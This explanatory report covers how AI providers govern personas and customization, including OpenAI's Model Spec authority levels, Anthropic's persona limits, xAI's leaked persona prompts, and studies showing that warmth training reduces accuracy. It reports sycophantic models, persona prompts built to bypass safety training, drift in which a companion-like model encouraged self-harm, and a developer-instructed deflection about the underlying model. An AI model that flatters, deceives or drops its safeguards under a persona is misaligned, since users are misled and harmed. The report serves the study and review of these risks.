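# Deciding which personas and customization options an AI product should allow

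## What users can change about an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks through conversation, and most let users adjust how they do it. A user can ask for a drier tone, pick a ready-made character, keep up a friendship or romance with a simulated partner, or build an assistant for other people to use. Each of these changes part of the model's persona, which is the consistent character, voice or role it adopts.

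The provider, the company that offers the product to the public, decides whether to offer each persona or customization option. When someone on a product team proposes a new persona, such as a sarcastic study partner or an affectionate girlfriend, the team must allow it, restrict it (to adults, for example) or refuse it. A setting that changes how an assistant talks may also change what it tells people and how much they rely on it, and a large provider makes this choice for hundreds of millions of users.

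### Four kinds of option

A style control raises or lowers one trait. ChatGPT has four, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, and each can be set to "more", "less" or the default. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with a request for job interview tips. The advice opens with "You've got this" when warmth is turned up and becomes a neutral account of what preparation should include when it is turned down, though OpenAI says it aims to keep the answer as long and complete as before.

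A preset is a whole persona or tone that the provider writes and the user picks from a menu. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT personalities lists six besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Efficient gives the direct answer first and leaves out small talk, while Cynical teases the user and then helps. OpenAI says that presets don't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows.

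Companion modes are personas designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user. Examples include Replika, on the market since 2017, and Ani, a newer animated character in xAI's Grok chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, describes the typical companion as a language model combined with a persona definition, a store of memories and a set of human-like cues. Court documents from 2024 list such cues at the companion service Character.AI, including typing indicators, an occasional "um" and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply. As Rijo points out, these cues don't improve the answers, but they make users more likely to think a person wrote them.

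Memory and initiative distinguish a companion from an assistant more than warmth does, since ChatGPT's Friendly preset is warm too. A companion refers back to last week's conversation and raises subjects unprompted. This makes the boundary harder to draw than the product names suggest. In October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI began letting some subscribers exchange texts with their "dot", an always-on agent that remembers context and sends messages on its own initiative. OpenAI sells dots as help with chores and work, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as catching an increase in an internet bill. But a team reviewing a persona for a dot would be reviewing a product that already has two features of a companion, memory and initiative.

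Finally, a custom assistant is one that a user or business configures on a provider's model, often for others to use. OpenAI calls its version a GPT, and *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists what goes into one: written instructions, sample opening questions, uploaded reference files, tools such as web search, and links to outside services. A business can also use OpenAI's programming interface to build an assistant into its own website or app, which makes the business a developer in the sense used here. Character.AI lets users create fictional characters in a similar way, and they have made more than eighteen million.

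This last kind is changing quickly. Personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create GPTs, which OpenAI is replacing with plugins. The standard retirement date for GPTs is 11 December 2026. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes plugins as bundles of reusable instructions and connected apps. Google is also replacing its equivalent, Gems, with "Skills". Gems became read-only on personal accounts on 17 November and will disappear from them a month later (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*).

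A GPT runs under its own instructions and ignores the user's saved memories, so a reviewer can test it more or less on its own. A plugin's instructions enter an ordinary ChatGPT conversation whenever they seem relevant, and Gemini users can use several Skills in one chat, so reviewers of plugins and Skills also have to consider combinations.

### How a setting reaches the model

A language model produces text by continuing the text it is given. It has no built-in setting for a trait like warmth, but a provider can influence what it writes in four ways.

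The simplest way to customize an assistant is through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user usually doesn't see. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fully describes a working example, a chat interface with eight personality sliders. Each slider had five positions, and each position had a written description of the behaviour it should produce. Whenever a participant sent a message, the software copied the current slider values into the prompt for GPT-4.1, without changing the model itself.

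OpenAI also used a system prompt update to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, according to its *Model release notes*. Prompts are quick to edit and easy to restore, but models follow them imperfectly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its executive Fidji Simo acknowledged in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that ChatGPT had sometimes kept using em dashes after users told it to stop, and that user-defined personalities could drift during a conversation.

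Users can also change an assistant through stored memory. The product saves facts and preferences from earlier conversations and adds some of them to the text that the model reads. This is similar to a longer prompt, but it can build up over months without the user ever deliberately choosing a persona.

Further training changes the model's own parameters. The provider scores sample answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used this method for a preset called Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures, and its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the mentions to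 other modes. Nerdy also had its own system prompt, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, so one preset can combine more than one method.

The remaining method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. Researchers can record these numbers while a model handles warm text and then cold text, calculate the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. A larger multiple gives a stronger effect, and the method requires no prompt or retraining. For persona settings, this is still a research technique, and the consumer products whose workings are public rely on prompts, memory and training instead.

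### One message, followed through

Suppose a ChatGPT user has chosen the Friendly preset and turned warmth up, but ChatGPT has also saved a preference for serious, professional replies that the user mentioned some months ago. The user then asks a sample question from OpenAI's help page: "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?"

OpenAI does not publish exactly how it assembles the model's input, but the sequence is probably close to the one in the slider study. The software collects OpenAI's general instructions, a description of Friendly, the request for extra warmth, the saved preference, the conversation so far and the new question. The model reads all of this as one text and has to reconcile the parts in its reply. Here the parts conflict, and OpenAI warns that a saved memory of this sort may override or mute the preset, so the user may get a rather sober reply and not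 know why.

Without that memory, the reply would probably resemble OpenAI's sample for the Friendly preset, which is a tentative yes. It begins "Probably", adds that this is no moral failing, and suggests setting the matter aside. The Efficient sample offers no judgment, on the grounds that the user is "assuming intent from silence" and cannot conclude anything without more data. OpenAI's samples of advice before a presentation also differ in content, with Efficient recommending that the user repeat one core message and Friendly recommending two slow breaths. These samples are illustrations rather than test results, but they suggest that a preset can affect more than style.

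The preset should matter much less if the user then asks for a draft of a follow-up text, because ChatGPT is supposed to fit drafts, code and other requested documents to the task. The user can also change the tone with an instruction in the chat, such as "just be blunt".

### Why providers offer options at all

The most obvious reason to allow customization is that people want different things from an assistant. Simo reports that some users want very direct, neutral responses and others want empathy and conversation. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* describes a scientist who wants something like a lab assistant and a person caring for an elderly relative who might prefer a supportive tone. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Simo wrote, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion by September 2026.

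Some users need these settings to make the product accessible. Screen readers read the name of each emoji aloud, so a blind user has a practical reason to reduce emoji, and someone who finds long passages tiring may need the Efficient preset to use the product comfortably. The voices OpenAI added in October 2026 include options for Hindi, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

Companies also have commercial reasons to offer these controls, including competition and the need to keep existing customers. ChatGPT's style controls arrived in December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* linked them to competition from Gemini and to the "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared over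 ChatGPT. After OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth, and the company brought it back for a time. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* says their feedback shaped the personality of later models and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues offer some evidence on whether one well-made default could replace customization. They gave 60 people their sliders and three situations to talk through: a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant sandwich, and a team project with an idle member. Participants shared a baseline preference for an agent that was engaging, serviceable and decent in all three situations, but beyond that, the settings they wanted varied with the task.

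The same person wants different things at different moments, which counts against both a default that behaves identically everywhere and a fixed preset. According to Simo's account of OpenAI's user research, most people need both directness and empathy, and want them from a single assistant that adapts to the context. A more adaptable default would therefore remove some of the need for menus, but not all of it. Two people can ask the same question in the same words, one hoping for bluntness and the other for gentleness, and the model may have no way to tell them apart.

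The study took about an hour per person and used invented scenarios. It recorded what people chose, not what was good for them, and much of the difficulty in approving personas comes from that difference. One name for the problem is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Simo writes that anyone able to edit a husband's traits might be tempted to make him always agree, and that this would plainly be a bad idea.

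Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI for emotional support that harms the user's wellbeing or other relationships. Simo, citing OpenAI's own safety research, calls such attachment extremely rare, though even a very small share of ChatGPT's users could be a lot of people. Providers also track engagement metrics, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. These can rise because a product is useful or because people find it hard to stop using, and providers can't tell which from the metrics alone. This is hardest to tell for companion products, whose commercial success, according to Rijo, is measured by the depth and length of the user's relationship with the AI.

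### What a decision has to settle

A team considering a proposed persona first has to establish what it changes. The persona's name is weak evidence of this, as OpenAI's sample answers suggest, and so is what the prompt's author intended. The team needs to see how the model behaves with the persona on, including in combination with the memories and other settings that real users will have.

A provider also has to decide who gets the option. OpenAI first offered dots only to adults on certain paid plans in supported markets, but it mentions no such limits when describing its personality presets. This includes deciding who may override whom. Large providers rank their own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's.

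Someone has to check each customization option, and for custom assistants it is often unclear who. OpenAI reviews plugins that carry its "Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, but tells organizations that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security review. The person who builds a GPT cannot read other people's conversations with it. This protects users' privacy, but it also means the builder may never learn that the GPT is treating someone badly.

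Some changes are easier to undo than others. Switching presets in ChatGPT changes every chat at once, including existing ones, while editing custom instructions, the guidance users write themselves, affects only future conversations, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. A provider can restore an old system prompt the same way it replaced it. The effects of training are harder to reverse. OpenAI switched off the Nerdy preset in March 2026, but its frequent references to goblins had by then spread beyond that preset, and they also appeared in early testing of a later model, GPT-5.5. Withdrawing an option can also disrupt users who depend on it. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns people who rely on someone else's public GPT that they may not have access to the plugin that replaces it.

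## How large providers limit what a setting can change

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave in ChatGPT and its other products. It gives an authority level to each of these rules and to each instruction from a developer or user. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, so a reviewer can tell from a rule's level who can change it.

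### The five authority levels

| Level | Who can change a rule at this level | Rules relevant to personas (October 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody | "Respect real-world ties"; never encourage self-harm, delusions or mania |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice; no erotica except in contexts such as art or science |
| Developer | OpenAI and developers | Give information on legal, medical and financial matters, but leave definitive advice to professionals |
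| User | OpenAI, developers and users, by explicit instruction | Be objective; don't be sycophantic; do not lie; no gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | OpenAI, developers and users, by explicit instruction or by implication | "Be warm"; "Be suitably professional"; no unprompted personal comments |

OpenAI splits the system prompt into a system message for its own instructions and a developer message, which has less authority, for the developer's. Even the system message cannot override a root rule. This has been explicit only since September 2025, when, according to OpenAI's release notes, the company moved the root level above the system level. Until then the two levels had equal authority.

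Before answering, the model should gather every instruction that might apply from the Model Spec and the conversation. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level replaces. Quoted text, uploaded files, web pages and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction hidden in a web page only as information.

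A developer can give quoted text some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's preferences in quotation marks and tells it to use them for style but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The preferences ask the assistant to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the correct response is to refuse but still thank them. Persona settings need the same separation of style from substance.

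Users can change a guideline without mentioning it. Someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual answer, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate permits swearing. A user's history, including stored memories, can have the same effect. User-level rules require an explicit instruction to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that people need to be able to count on truthfulness and objectivity, so these should not change with the tone of a conversation. Requiring an explicit request for a different factual stance keeps the change visible.

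### What ChatGPT's menu may change

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's first four presets, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, with GPT-5 in August 2025. In November it renamed them Cynical, Efficient, Friendly and Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. It later withdrew Nerdy, leaving the present six.

OpenAI commits that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customization and personalization should never override any principle above the guideline level. A setting can therefore raise or lower warmth, which is a guideline, but ChatGPT's Friendly preset should not make it any more willing to tell a comforting lie, because honesty is a user-level rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. A sympathetic reply that admits nobody can predict this is acceptable, but telling him he will surely be forgiven if he is truly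 sorry is a violation, because even white lies are not allowed.

OpenAI limits voice in a similar way. ChatGPT may change its tone, pace and vocabulary within the range of a human speaker, and it may use an accent if asked. But it must keep the preset voice that the user or developer selected. OpenAI doesn't explain this rule, but a model that could depart from its preset voices might imitate real people.

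Taken literally, the commitment on customization would rule out some of OpenAI's own presets. "Be rationally optimistic" and "Be interesting and interested" are both user-level rules, which puts them above the guidelines. A Cynical preset seems to conflict with the first, and an Efficient preset that leaves out small talk with the second. OpenAI presumably treats choosing a preset as an explicit user instruction, which can change user-level rules. But a custom instruction such as "always agree with me" is also explicit, so on this reading the commitment protects users less than it first appears to.

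In a later, narrower explanation, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. This limits what OpenAI may do to users without their knowledge, but leaves open how far users may change the assistant for themselves. A product team that adopts a similar rule should decide whether it also covers changes users choose, because that determines whether the product can offer a preset that flatters them.

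OpenAI also keeps changing the default personality that the presets modify. It made the default more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In early March it cut caveats and overly declarative phrasing, and two weeks later it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe". A May update aimed for more natural everyday conversation and fewer bullet points. Some of these updates came with new models. A preset's effect can change while its name and description stay the same, so a team can't rely in June on a test it ran in January.

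### A request for an exclusive partner

Suppose an adult asks ChatGPT to be a flirtatious girlfriend who wants nobody else in his life and agrees with everything he says. The Model Spec treats these traits differently.

The affectionate tone is the easiest part to allow. By default, ChatGPT should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, but this is a guideline that OpenAI explicitly lets users change.

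Constant agreement conflicts with the user-level rules on sycophancy, honesty and objectivity. The user has explicitly asked for it, though, and OpenAI tells its models not to impose an objective point of view on role-play, so the girlfriend may agree that his favourite band is the best in the world. But OpenAI's test for a lie is whether the user reasonably expects the truth, and he probably does if he asks her whether his chest pain is serious or whether to put his savings into one stock. If he describes a delusion or a plan to hurt himself, a root rule prohibits the model from going along with it, even if the character would.

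The rules on flirtation are less clear. Under "Respect real-world ties", the assistant may not escalate emotional closeness through "undue emotional familiarity or proactive flirtation". The word "proactive" suggests that the model could flirt back if the user flirts first. OpenAI's examples don't settle this because neither user in them asks the model to flirt; one is lonely and the other confesses romantic feelings. A girlfriend persona that opens each conversation by flirting would be hard to defend, even if the user chose it. Explicit sexual content falls under a system-level rule, which users can't relax, though OpenAI could do so for adults through a system message.

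The model must refuse an exclusive relationship, because the same root rule forbids any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". No preset, custom instruction or developer message can change this rule. OpenAI's example of a violation is a reply that tells the user not to worry about other people, because "I see you like they never could". In the acceptable reply, the model thanks the user for sharing his feelings and says they are fine as long as they don't damage his real relationships or lead him to withdraw from what matters in his life.

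He should therefore get an affectionate character who may flirt when he does, agrees with him on matters of taste, and encourages him to see his friends. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which they should get much less.

OpenAI added the relationship rule in October 2025, in the same update that extended its self-harm rule to delusions and mania. In the August 2026 revision, OpenAI clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, in line with the teen version of ChatGPT it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It also explained how models should handle false or unsupported premises, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance written for models that could not reason before answering. OpenAI's summary of the revision mentions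 no change to the authority levels or to the relationship rule for adults.

### What developers may change

OpenAI's commitment on customization covers only its own consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who use its API to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to, reasoning that it may not make sense in every case.

This gives developers a good deal of control, some of which helps users. For example, a developer can set up a maths tutor that gives hints instead of answers, and the tutor should keep to this even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. But a developer can also instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks for its view, the model should argue against the policy as if the opinion were its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that the developer changed the default.

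In another example, a company tells its assistant, Fred, to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. The correct answer is for Fred to say that it isn't sure and is just a bot. Developers may also keep a persona's instructions confidential, so users often can't check them. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and OpenAI can act against a developer's account, but only after a violation has happened and someone has noticed it.

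OpenAI justifies this latitude by arguing that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That argument is plausible for an assistant that refuses too much, but much weaker for a companion that flatters its users or makes them feel guilty for leaving, because such a persona may well attract and keep customers. OpenAI has committed not to optimize its own models' responses for time on site that doesn't benefit users, but a developer whose income depends on long conversations has made no such commitment.

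People who build custom GPTs inside ChatGPT have less freedom than developers with their own apps. They count as developers, but OpenAI says that in ChatGPT the assistant must not let third-party customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A one-sided political persona might therefore be acceptable on a campaign group's website but not as a custom GPT.

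The root and system rules still apply everywhere, including in a companion app built by another company. As written, they let the developer create a girlfriend persona who always agrees with the user, but not one who tells him to give up his friends.

### What holds under any persona at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. It addresses many of the same questions with fewer fixed rules and relies more on the model's judgement. A developer can give Claude another name and personality, confine it to certain tasks, tell it to withhold information, and widen or narrow what users may change. Users have somewhat less control by default, but they can, for example, ask for crude language or harsh feedback, or ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. Anthropic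 wants Claude to be more cautious about requests to loosen its behaviour than about requests to be more careful.

The constitution compares a persona to an actor's role, which can change Claude's manner but not its underlying values. Developers cannot override several protections for users. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and it should not manipulate users against their own interests or demean them in ways they wouldn't want. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

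The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. Claude can answer in character when a user sets up a detective story and asks the detective whether he is human, because the question is part of the story. But a customer who starts to wonder whether "Sam from support" is a real person is asking sincerely, and Sam has to admit to being an AI.

OpenAI gives this protection less authority. Its Model Spec makes the rules against lying and pretending to be human user-level defaults, which developers can override with explicit instructions, though OpenAI's usage policies may still forbid the deception. A reviewer approving a human-sounding persona should treat admitting to being an AI when a user sincerely asks as a fixed requirement, as Anthropic does. The admission takes very little away from the persona, and users who sincerely ask have an obvious interest in the answer.

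OpenAI is stricter on exclusive relationships, where it has a root rule. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether users would endorse their reliance on it if they thought it over. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also help them find other sources of support. This approach can adapt to unusual cases, such as a housebound user with few other people to talk to, but it is harder to test because reviewers can search transcripts for claims of exclusivity much more easily than for failures of judgement.

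### What other providers have put on the menu

Google has mostly left personas to its users. People can save standing instructions for Gemini, and Gems let them write a whole character.

Microsoft added ready-made options to its Copilot assistant in October 2025. Mico is an optional animated character for voice conversations. Real Talk is a conversation style designed to counter sycophancy by challenging the user's assumptions, whereas most presets adjust friendliness or formality. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that month that the company would not offer erotica.

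Meta opened AI Studio in the United States in July 2024. It let people create characters and share them on Meta's apps, including Instagram, so users rather than Meta's staff made many of the available characters.

xAI has written the most extreme personas of its own, including the companion Ani. In August 2025, 404 Media and TechCrunch reported that Grok's website was exposing the system prompts for several of them. The list included ordinary roles such as a homework helper, but also an "unhinged comedian" and a "crazy conspiracist". The conspiracist's prompt told the model to hold wild theories about everything, to sincerely believe them, and to behave like someone who spends a lot of time on the forum 4chan and watching Infowars videos. It also told the model to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions.

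Under OpenAI's rules, a user could ask for much the same character as role-play, and he would know the theories were part of an act because he had requested it. When a provider offers the character on a menu, it writes the instructions itself and usually hides them. The user sees only a label, and may not realize that the provider has told the model to present its claims as sincere beliefs and to prolong the conversation. If OpenAI offered this persona in ChatGPT, it would be using a system message to compromise objectivity, which it has promised not to do.

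The leak also gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a persona's name with its instructions. "Conspiracist" describes the persona fairly accurately, but no user could have inferred the instruction about follow-up questions from the name. If providers published the prompts of their ready-made personas, anyone could check for instructions like this. Publishing the prompt would not be enough for a persona that the provider had also trained into the model, as OpenAI did with Nerdy.

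### Where written limits fail

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, and OpenAI says the models don't fully comply. It usually writes the document zero to three months ahead of the models, so some rules describe behaviour it hasn't yet trained. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it can't cover every situation that comes up among hundreds of millions of users. A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new setting.

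This last problem matters especially for personas. If few of its training examples involved jealous characters, a model might learn to avoid possessive language in its ordinary voice but still use it when playing one. OpenAI's rule covers both cases, but only a test with the persona switched on would show whether the model still follows it.

In March 2026, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests of how well models follow its Model Spec. The tests cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and says a small part of it comes from judging older models by more recent rules. With so few examples per rule, the tests can show that a model has misunderstood a rule, but they can't show that it follows the rule under every preset, memory and custom instruction.

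A written rule against a behavior is not enough to prevent it. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, which it then withdrew. In June, the company also reversed an update to o4-mini that seemed purely stylistic. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but within a week automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

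## How changing tone can change accuracy and safety

The o4-mini update is one sign that changing a model's style can also affect its other behavior. Several research groups have tested this directly by giving a model a new tone and checking what else changed.

### Measuring a persona's effect

The basic measure compares the same prompts under two conditions:

*persona effect = failure rate with the persona − failure rate without it*

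Suppose a team puts 500 medical questions to its assistant. The default gets 50 wrong, or 10 percent, and a proposed affectionate persona gets 90 wrong, or 18 percent. The persona raises the error rate by 8 percentage points, a relative increase of 80 percent. It helps to report both figures, because a relative increase alone can make a small change look large. For example, a rise from one wrong answer to two is a 100 percent increase.

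The total can also hide changes that offset each other. If the persona corrected 20 of the default's mistakes and introduced 60 new ones, the effect would still be 8 points, but a reviewer would most need to read those 60 answers. A small difference may also be due to chance, depending on how many prompts the team ran.

The measured effect of a persona depends on the baseline. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares every persona with the same model given no persona, a control that some earlier studies left out. When it tests a group of personas that should make no difference, it scores the group by its worst member. This rule makes sense for a menu of presets, where a good average could conceal one bad option.

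### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and then tested their factual accuracy. The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic, validating and informal, while keeping their meaning and factual content. They then trained each model on the rewritten conversations.

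The researchers tested the models before and after warmth training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. An increase of 8.6 points means 43 more wrong answers on a set of 500 medical questions.

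The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), published under the same title, gives examples. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might respond that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm model might begin, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

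The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Both models received the same sad messages, so the difficulty of those messages alone can't explain the wider gap. When the user admired or deferred to the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

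False beliefs had a similar effect to sadness. When users added a false belief to a question, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap reached 12.1 points when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, and companion products encourage messages of that kind. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the task averages and presumably describes the harder conditions.

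Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A provider that ran only these tests could have approved most of the warm models.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* first appeared in July 2025. The version *Nature* published in April 2026 has a more cautious title and an extra control on GPT-4o. It says the effect in real products could be larger, because companies may train on more intimate conversations than the study used, or smaller, because they may use better training methods and real users may seldom combine a personal disclosure with a factual question.

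### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

Any further training can damage a model, so the retraining itself might have caused the errors. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models' shorter replies didn't explain the gap either, because the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

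Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the right comparison is a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They trained three small models, each with around 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

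| Model and test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |

The persona's effect on Llama's handling of misconceptions is 9 points compared with the model before training, but zero compared with the model trained on the original replies. Qwen lost 9 points on trivia, but it lost 5 points even when training didn't change its tone, so warmth accounts for only the other 4. The warm DeepSeek model did better than the neutral one.

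The two studies may disagree less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, using about a tenth as many conversations as Shi and colleagues, who trained much smaller models. Small models trained on a lot of loosely related chat may well lose accuracy whatever the chat's tone, while in larger models the tone seems to matter.

A further experiment by Shi and colleagues also leaves open the possibility that warmth itself does some harm. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the kinds of task in their tests. Uniformly warm training on this set left Llama's and DeepSeek's scores on trivia and misconceptions unchanged. But all three warm models lost between 9 and 23 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Versions trained to vary their tone by task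 scored 7 to 29 points higher on that test than the uniformly warm ones. Shi and colleagues didn't include a neutral version this time, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from warmth.

A provider has to test a retrained persona whichever side is right. If retraining causes most of the loss in accuracy and safety, a blunt preset made by retraining needs the same checks as a friendly one.

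### Asking for warmth in a prompt

A provider can also request warmth in the system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models, using the same warmth instructions. Accuracy again fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. Accuracy fell most when users stated false beliefs, by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Shi and colleagues got more mixed results from prompts. A warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2 to 62.0 percent. Its school mathematics score fell from 91.5 percent with a minimally warm prompt to 84.6 percent with an extremely warm one. But the warm prompt raised the small Llama model's mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, probably because the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model reason. It also halved that model's medical reasoning score, from 43.4 to 21.7 percent.

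Making a model warmer can therefore reduce its accuracy, whether through training or a prompt. The effect of a prompt is harder to predict because it can vary so much between models.

Many persona prompts don't hurt performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told nine open models that they were experts in the subject of a test, such as biology or algebra, and ran them on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. This is reassuring for a product like a maths tutor, although Gemma-2-27b did significantly worse on 22 percent of tasks when told it was a very narrow specialist.

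The same researchers gave the models details that should have been irrelevant, such as a name or a favourite colour. Some of these details lowered a model's score by almost 30 points. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such details, but the finding is a reason to test the exact wording of a persona, including its biography.

### How a model represents a character

Measurements inside models partly explain these side effects. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, like the average difference between warm and cold text described earlier. According to *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), developers can use these vectors to monitor and control shifts in character during training and after release. Training can also push a model along these directions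 in ways its developers did not intend.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in the same way in *The Assistant Axis*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the MATS research programme. They told three open models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' activations as they answered 240 questions in each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from characters such as a bard or a ghost to roles such as an evaluator or a consultant. The default assistant was close to the consultant's end.

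The assistant axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the other roles. Pushing a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and maker, but after being pushed this way it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

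A cynical preset could move Llama 3.3 70B further from this default than a friendly one would. In that model, "sarcastic" and "flippant" were among the traits least like the assistant's, while "patient" and "supportive" were among the most similar. Because a supportive manner is already part of the default, these results also suggest that something other than distance from it makes warm models inaccurate.

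Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one message and a harmful request in the next. The further the role moved the model from the assistant persona, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "demon" role produced more harmful answers than "angel", even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Personas written specifically to get around safety training led the three models to give harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of question without a persona.

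A model can also drift from its usual character without being told to change. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. How close a model stayed depended mainly on the user's latest message, so one emotional disclosure could shift it. In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and encouraged the idea of self-harm when the user hinted at it. Conversations with a companion persona would begin as the kind in which these models drifted most.

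*ContextEcho* (2026), which covers 23 models from 10 organizations, reports that models can drift out of character in long coding sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, while one hardly changed. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the character, but a single reminder of the intended manner largely restored it.

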